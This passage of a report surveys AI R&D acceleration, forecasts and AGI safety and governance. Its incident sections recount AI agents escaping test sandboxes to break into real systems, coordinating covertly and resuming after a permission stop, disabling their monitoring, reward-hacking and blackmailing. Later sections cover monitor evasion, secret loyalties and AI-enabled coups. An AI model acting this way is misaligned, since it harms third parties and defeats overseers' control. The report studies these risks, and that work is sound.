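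OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the agents themselves. Suppose agents always completed 80 per cent of monitoring tasks and 20 per cent of all others. If monitoring grew from 5 to 43 per cent of tasks, overall success would double from 23 to 46 per cent even though the agents had not improved. A shift that large in seven months is unlikely, but monitoring did grow noticeably during the year, so a smaller shift may explain part of the rise.

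A completion rate also overstates the time saved. A researcher would need 300 hours to do 100 three-hour tasks. If an agent attempts them first, and the researcher spends half an hour checking each result and redoes every failure from scratch, the researcher still works 281 hours at a 23 per cent success rate. At 46 per cent, the total falls to 212 hours, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. In practice, people often step in partway through when an agent is failing. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed at least one intervention.

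People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and very little of the text that agents produced was planning of this kind. Agents were much better at fixing broken research software. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with stuck experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI progress as a whole comes from Anthropic, which let outsiders investigate, whereas OpenAI measured its own agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free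 tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's claim is narrower and covers only well-specified tasks, the kind on which AI has improved most.

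The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

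Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. That pattern no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included.

METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration implies that AI multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). This is the least certain number in the assessment, because nobody observed how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

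Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the debate. The most serious omission is the analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw none that would prevent further acceleration, which is the finding a supporter of the normal-technology view would want to check.

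In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

This assessment is still much better than asking employees how much faster they feel. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people are poorly calibrated when they answer such surveys. The same caution applies to an OpenAI survey that asked researchers about a hypothetical trade. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep its coding agents.

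### Why faster work need not mean equally fast progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree, and his mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person.

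The result depends on how much code contributes to research. With everything else fixed, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research if output rises with the square root of the amount of code, and twice the research if it rises with the cube root. If agents write wordier code than people, the eightfold figure is too high.

Researchers also have to wait for experiments. A ten-week project might involve four weeks of coding and analysis and six weeks of training runs. If agents do the coding and analysis eight times as fast, the project still takes six and a half weeks, so it finishes only about 1.5 times as fast. More chips could shorten the wait, but other projects need them too. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

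In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the compute researchers used on them fell by 59 per cent in a week in the workloads the company analysed. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, making up about 85 per cent of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI's supply of compute had grown too, so the record can't be attributed entirely to agents.

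Ramez Naam found a gap between benchmark trends and OpenAI's internal results. This is another reason for caution, because scores on well-defined tasks can improve much faster than research itself does.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Researchers can also get more out of a fixed supply of chips by running better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this, separately from how well they code. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each of the eight AI research problems had a budget of 40 hours on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

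A model's multiplier is the computing an expert needs to reach a certain result, divided by the computing the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, at about a thirtieth of what the experts cost. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the human standard of 1. In the ten-week project, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the six weeks of training runs to 2.6. Combined with faster coding, this would make the project about three times as fast, compared with 1.5 times from faster coding alone.

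The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute they used, has doubled roughly every 15 months throughout. This means models now reach good results much faster, but their best results are improving at the same rate as before. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to check and give fast feedback, which favours AI.

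AI agents have also carried out complete projects in Anthropic's alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude agents try to fix ten known faults, such as flattery, deception and inventing facts, in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

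For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on an idea for the same tests. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people proposed ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. It is more telling that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a person $150, so companies have a strong incentive to use agents for this kind of search.

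Researchers must also decide which problems are worth working on, before there is any score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time.

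With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so Fable 5 did barely better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. This suggests that the newer models' judgement had not caught up with their coding, but it isn't evidence that their judgement had got worse.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *IdeaTaste* and also found a gap between models and scientists. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what scientists published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. However, the test rewards proposals that match what scientists published, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

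These results are fairly consistent. AI can now search for ways to reach a measurable goal that people have defined, and it may do so more efficiently than experts. It is much weaker at setting the goal. Another problem is that some faults don't show up in any score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

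### Output and jobs

Companies outside the laboratories are adopting agents quickly, though from a low base. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. More than a tenth of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Almost everyone at OpenAI used Codex, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. By June the median OpenAI employee in a legal role was generating 13 times as much AI text a month as in the previous November, though this doesn't measure how much more legal work got done.

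So far the economy has gained more from building AI than from using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that data centre construction has raised US output by about 0.3 per cent. The increase is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history because most of the money is spent on imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that buys foreign equipment, only $3 billion counts towards US output. Furman puts the total at about 0.6 per cent when he includes the effects of the accompanying stock market boom.

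Both parts of that gain could have occurred without AI making anyone more productive. Building the data centres would have added as much even if they had then stood idle, and the stock market's contribution could reverse if share prices fell. Furman calls the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

There is even less evidence on employment. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer science programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, and press reports linked the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. But enrolment reflects students' fears about the job market, which could be wrong. The figure also relates to programming, the occupation where agents are most capable, so it gives little indication of what is happening to clerks, accountants or nurses.

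The normal-technology view predicts all this for the early years. The epochal view also predicts it for a time when no model can meet an employer's standard on its own, and in Epoch AI's tests none could.

### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

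The team at METR, which specializes in measuring AI, also had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Most of these missed forecasts were about benchmarks, revenue and research speed. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI's abilities to improve rapidly, so a forecaster who underestimated its progress in mathematics could still be right about the economy. The record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI's abilities, but a much weaker reason to expect 30 per cent economic growth.

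Earlier this year, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind in November, largely because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics, and now expects it to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

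AI research is like mathematics in that a computer can grade many results automatically, and *TasteVal* suggests that models are already strong at research of that kind. But a proof is finished when the checker accepts it, while a new training method has to keep working at a scale that may take months and a lot of money to test. Patel's inference from mathematics is therefore reasonable for the parts of AI research with quick, reliable scores, but the poor results on *TASTE* are more relevant to the rest.

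Changing a single input can also shift a forecast substantially. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, a substitution they call naive, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year, so his projection can be checked soon.

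### Measurements that would settle the question

Repeating METR's assessment in late 2027 would help most in showing whether AI has given Anthropic a one-off boost or better models keep making research faster. Progress should still be about twice as fast as in 2024–25 if the boost was one-off, and clearly faster than that if research keeps speeding up. Outsiders could tell which explanation was right only if Anthropic let METR publish its analysis of bottlenecks.

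Within months, OpenAI could fix the problem of changing tasks by setting aside a few hundred real research tasks and giving the same ones to each new agent. To find out how far compute limits progress, it could also give some teams twice as many chips and others twice as many agents for three months, then have judges compare the results without knowing which teams had received what. The company says it will keep tracking signs of self-improvement but has not given a date for its next update. Its target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

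METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines a threefold acceleration as effective compute multiplying by as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters estimated the chance of this happening in some two-year period before 2029. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. It should be clear by early 2029 whether this has happened, but such growth would not prove that AI was the cause, because a burst of spending on chips could also produce it.

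Economic statistics will show a large effect of AI on growth much sooner than a small one. Suppose US growth averages 2 per cent a year and typically differs from that by 1.5 percentage points. Economists would need about 36 years of data to be reasonably confident that the average had risen to 2.5 per cent, the effect Tyler Cowen expects. A jump to 10 per cent would stand out in the first year.

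## What would have to be ready before the transition

Nobody can yet tell whether AI research will keep speeding up, so developers and governments have to prepare for AGI without knowing how long they have. With most technologies, they can release a product in stages, watch for harm and then fix its causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same for most risks from AI. It makes an exception for severe harm, meaning damage great enough to hurt humanity as a whole, because the first case might already be a catastrophe. But people who prepare before they have clear evidence may prepare for the wrong thing.

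In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest a way to decide which problems to work on first. More capable AI could help to solve many of the problems that AI causes, so people can leave some of them until that AI is available. They need to start earlier on problems that will arrive before then, and on those where early decisions rule out later remedies. This approach assumes that the later AI will give honest help.

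### Reliable behaviour when people cannot check the work

Developers train a model by rewarding good work, so someone or something must be able to tell good work from bad. That gets harder as models become more capable than the people who check them. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They think AI might by then be doing much of the research on its successors. People would have little time to notice a fault, and an unreliable system could spoil the research meant to find its faults.

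In the first of their plan's two parts, developers would try to train a model that pursues the goals they intend, using AI to help judge its work. For example, one copy of a model might repair a bank's payment software while another earns a reward for finding flaws in the repair. The second copy might point out that a customer could now withdraw the same money twice. A human judge who would never have found the fault could still confirm it. The method fails if both copies miss the same fault, or if they collude.

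In case the training fails, developers would also treat the model like an employee who might be dishonest, limiting its access and recording what it does. Shah and colleagues call the whole plan a research agenda, with many problems unsolved. In 2025 developers could argue that a model was too weak to cause severe harm even if it tried, but Shah and colleagues expected that argument to stop working soon. Nobody can yet inspect a model's internal workings well enough to certify it as safe.

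Events in 2026 tested both parts of the plan. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models escaped their isolated computers during a cybersecurity test in July, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another messages, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm".

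Tasks that may have had no solution drove much of this behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents already had the right answer but carried on for days because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it. One agent stopped because it had no permission to go further, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part.

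Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. In each, the model gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. According to CyberScoop, one model recognised that its target was real and kept attacking, another reached the same conclusion but then reasoned its way out of it, and the newest stopped. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

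Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces such behaviour partly to flawed training tasks that reward cheating. In the spring the company had flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for various faults. To test the effect of such tasks, it trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the same model misbehaved less, which is good evidence that the flawed tasks caused the change. But Anthropic had concentrated the flaws on purpose, so the experiment does not show how much such flaws contributed to the real incidents.

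These failures look more like recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task than a plan to gain power. In an earlier risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found no sign of dangerous long-term goals, but saw the model misbehave to complete tasks. Less serious cases continued into the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several, including cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have and got around a fee to access data.

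Developers can correct faults they know about. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that training eliminated blackmail from one set of tests, where an older model had resorted to it in up to 96 per cent of cases. Developers do not always use the safeguards they have. OpenAI had not applied its ordinary ChatGPT set-up in the July test, but found that it could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure there. Automated monitoring catches much misbehaviour where developers run it, but it is not dependable enough to use alone, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened it. These measures do not solve the harder problem of faults that neither people nor their tests can recognise.

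### Safeguards for networks of agents

The agents in OpenAI's incident influenced one another, so testing each one alone would have missed part of the danger. If AGI first appears as a patchwork of agents, most of the danger could lie in how they interact. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence.

The first requirement is the design of the market in which agents trade. Its operator would separate it from the open internet, tie every agent to a legal owner and halt trading when activity surged. Agents would also put down a deposit before taking on risky work, but deposits work well only if overseers catch cheating often enough. If an agent could gain $500 by cheating and overseers caught one case in four, the deposit would have to exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If they caught only one case in 100, it would have to exceed $50,000, which would shut out many small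 firms.

The second layer is the safety of each agent. Before entering the market, an agent would have to show that it resists manipulation and that a command to stop would halt both the agent and any work it had passed to others. In the third layer, monitoring, overseers would look for collusion and sudden jumps in ability. They would keep some thresholds secret, because agents might learn to stay just below a known limit. The last layer is regulation, which includes insurance and rules on who pays for harm that many agents cause together.

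If each layer independently stopped 90 per cent of dangerous actions, only one in 10,000 would get past all four. But some of the layers rely on the same records, so an agent that could falsify them might deceive the monitors, keep its deposit and escape liability. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures do not yet exist in working form. They also see a conflict between safety and usefulness, because a market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel for doing so is a possible escape route. Companies are meanwhile connecting agents without such a market, and will find it harder to add identities and records once millions of agents depend on one another.

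Two sets of experiments show why safe agents may not make a safe network. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine copies, a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

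Single agents tended to favor catching the disease, while teams of the stronger models tended to favor saving money. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the detection rate of the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from how capable or well behaved the model is alone.

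Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. The average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4 once they controlled for whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. That drop may exaggerate the effect, because the AI that labelled these behaviours knew how each run had ended. The link was weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

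In that experiment all the agents shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the users compete for something scarce, in 77 scenarios. In one group of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent that served everyone. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

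Different settings needed different remedies. In a simulated clinic, firmer instructions on booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. In shared food orders and travel bookings, the problem was that agents often completed the purchase before reading messages they had already been sent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, 45.5 per cent succeeded with no changes, compared with 73.1 per cent under a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages.

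These fixes take little effort, but someone must have the authority to impose them. A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but rival companies' agents may have no common manager. The companies may also reject a single coordinator, which *Worse Together* used as its standard of comparison. The agents in these experiments did not trade at market prices or risk deposits, so the experiments did not test the market layer.

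### Misuse and stolen models

An AGI that reliably did what its user wanted would also be more useful to a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think developers can in principle avoid this trade-off, but will need technical controls and, especially, good governance to do so.

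Google DeepMind's approach is to test whether a model has a dangerous ability, then train it to refuse harmful requests, restrict who can use it and watch for abuse. Testers who try to break these defences get advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defences work, because a real attacker may spend far more time trying. Removing the dangerous ability from the model would be better, but researchers have not found a reliable way to do it without damaging useful abilities.

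All these defences fail if someone steals the model's weights. A thief could run the copy without restrictions, and the developer could neither recall it nor switch it off. Strong security therefore has to be in place before a model gains the dangerous ability. In 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to its weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps are evidence of the company's effort, but they don't establish whether a determined state could still steal a model.

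Testing creates another weak point because testers often run a model with fewer safeguards than customers get, sometimes on another organisation's computers, to find out what it can do. Anthropic now asks these organisations to confirm before they begin that the test environment is sealed and the task is solvable, and to tell the model explicitly what it may not do.

One careful company cannot prevent misuse, because attackers can turn to a less careful rival's model. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to soon match the abilities of those in the July incident. Restricting access still gives defenders time. If rivals needed six months to catch up, hospitals and power companies could use the stronger model during those months to find and repair flaws.

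### Seizures of power

A well-secured and obedient AGI would still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that they keep after a government adopts them. Or a group could get exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

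Past plotters needed many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but they show how much protection a country could lose by automating its army and civil service.

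A coup carried out with AI may be impossible to reverse, because those who seized power would control the AI that could have helped to remove them. An AI with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on if it helped to train the next generation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit models for secret loyalties and give several institutions access to the strongest systems.

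Most of these measures are still proposals. Limits on access to weights protect against a thief or a lone employee, but not against a chief executive who controls the limits. Audits for secret loyalties are also limited, since Shah and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet look inside a model and check whether it only appears to share its developers' aims. Safeguards can also become targets, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever captured the central system for supervising agents could turn it against everyone else.

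Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which implies that an AI that can plan a coup cannot carry it out without weapons, accounts or people willing to obey. It is therefore most urgent to act before governments give AI systems control of those things, which could happen before or after AGI arrives.

### Losing influence and income without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over most of these roles, the people in charge will have less reason to pay attention to everyone else. Each step might be reasonable in itself, as when a firm automates its accounts to keep up with a competitor or a ministry uses AI to draft its rules. The changes could reinforce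 one another, because companies that grew rich from AI could pay for campaigns against limits on it.

Income is the most direct concern. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year and workers receive 60. AI then triples output to 300, but the workers' share falls to 5 per cent, so their income drops by three-quarters to 15 units. A tax of 45 units on the owners' 285, about 16 per cent, would bring workers back to 60. The country could easily afford this tax, but workers who can no longer strike effectively may find it hard to secure.

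People have more bargaining power while employers and governments still need them, so it will be easier to win a lasting claim on AI's profits before their labour loses its value. Alaska's oil dividend is a small precedent. The state has paid it to residents yearly since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money. A public fund can spread wealth widely, but it needs strong legal protection if people are going to live on it. Nobody has tested such a scheme as a replacement for most wages.

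The argument is weaker if people remain essential. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that human bottlenecks will persist even when AI does every well-specified task, workers will keep much of their influence. Citizens might also use their own AI advisers to follow legislation and organise. Even so, rights are less secure if people can defend them only by persuading those in power, not by withholding their work.

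### Which preparations can wait

Applied to these problems, MacAskill and Moorhouse's test gives a different answer for different parts of each one.

| Problem | What has to be ready early, and why | What later AI could help with |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable behaviour | Ways to check the first AI systems that do safety research, because later work will depend on them | Methods for controlling superintelligence |
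| Networks of agents | Identities, activity records and stop commands, which are hard to add to a network already in use | The best fees, deposits and trading rules |
| Misuse and theft | Protection of model weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy | Repairs to less critical software |
| Seizures of power | Limits on who can command the strongest systems, because a usurper could block any correction | Better ways for institutions to share control |
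| Loss of influence and income | A secure public claim on AI's profits, while people still have bargaining power | The size and form of payments |

The work in the last column can wait only if trustworthy help arrives in time. AI agents are already good at correcting faults that a test can measure, as Anthropic's experiments on small models showed. But they are much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing, so they might not be able to warn researchers who are working on the wrong problem.

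### One model, a network or gradual change

If general ability first appears in one company's model, that company can test it before release and restrict its use. The priorities would be reliable behaviour, secure weights and limits on who can give the model orders, all of which would have to be in place before internal testing starts, because a model can cause harm without being released. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

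If general ability appears in a network, no single company could test the whole network or switch it off. Agent identities, shared records, liability rules and a way to stop delegated work would become more urgent. A law that applied only when a developer released a powerful new model might never be triggered. A developer that expects to build AGI as one model would need some of these safeguards too, because copies of a single model can form a network that nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did.

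Gradual progress would give people more chances to find and fix problems. Shah and colleagues rely on the assumption that AI's abilities won't make large, sudden jumps as developers add compute and research effort. But small steps can still come quickly if AI speeds up research.

A gradual change would also make it harder to agree on when to act. If AI brings a series of transformations, as Genewein and colleagues suggest it might, governments waiting for AGI might never agree that it had arrived. They could instead choose measurable triggers in advance. For example, if the share of national income that goes to workers fell from 60 to 50 per cent, a public fund could automatically start buying shares in AI companies. If AI agents handled a set share of a country's payments, the law could require every agent to have a registered owner.

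## Who decides, and under what rules

Even if a trigger is chosen in advance, someone needs the authority to decide when it has been met, and others will distrust the decision if that person stands to gain from it. OpenAI and Microsoft had this problem for seven years because their contracts made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a deal needs something more concrete than the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. In 2023 OpenAI said the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Deciding that it had would have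 kept the new technology out of Microsoft's licence, so the board members led the organisation that would benefit from their decision.

An agreement from the same year reportedly defined AGI by profits. OpenAI would reach it once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check past profits, but the two companies could still have disputed whether a system was able to generate that much, because that is a forecast.

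In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The verdict would matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 either way. But if the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft's exclusive rights and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would still end, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. In the announcement, Microsoft did not say who would be on the panel or what test they would apply.

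The panel never had to rule under those terms. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. Microsoft lost nothing when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" five months later.

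### A proposal to audit definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes a procedure called DAF-AGI for examining a definition before anyone relies on it. A reviewer first marks the definition low, partial or high on five points:

1. whether independent evaluators could test it
2. whether it requires breadth that a claimant cannot narrow after seeing the results
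3. whether it states how autonomous the system must be
4. whether it specifies the people or standard for comparison
5. whether results stay comparable when the rule changes

The reviewer then records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. The reviewer does not give a total score, because a well-designed test could raise the total and hide a conflict of interest.

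OpenAI's charter definition gets "partial" on all five points. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues gets "high" on three and "partial" on autonomy and stability. Aguilera Briones also examines the claim that the systems of 2023–2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim succeeds only if the person making it is allowed to choose the tasks.

Aguilera Briones selected and scored the definitions alone, so nobody knows whether other reviewers would give the same marks. The questions about authorship and certification are useful even without the marks, especially for countries that adopt definitions written by others. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive 1.12 per cent of global AI investment, and they have little say over the thresholds that AI companies and foreign regulators write. OpenAI and Microsoft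 could renegotiate their clause when it no longer suited them, but a country that had copied their definition into its law would have had no part in that negotiation.

### Compute and capability as legal thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly based their rules on training compute or specific dangerous abilities rather than on AGI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶.

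Compute is an attractive threshold because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can check it without a theory of intelligence. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Universities and small firms rarely train models near any of these thresholds.

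However, a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both thresholds. Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses while answering or the capability gained through integration. A better harness can greatly raise a model's score without further training, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If five companies linked five specialist models, each trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, none would reach the European threshold, however capable the network became. The European Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of business users, but a network may have no single provider to regulate.

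A threshold based on a dangerous ability is closer to the harm that lawmakers want to prevent. But a test shows only what a model did with the tester's tools and budget. Suppose each attempt to break into a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. A tester who makes 100 attempts will see no break-in about 90 per cent of the time, whereas an attacker who makes 5,000 is almost certain to succeed. Evaluators would need to match a serious attacker's tools and budget, and repeat the test when either improved. They also cannot test a model until it exists, and by then it may already be able to cause harm.

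### Voluntary review in the United States

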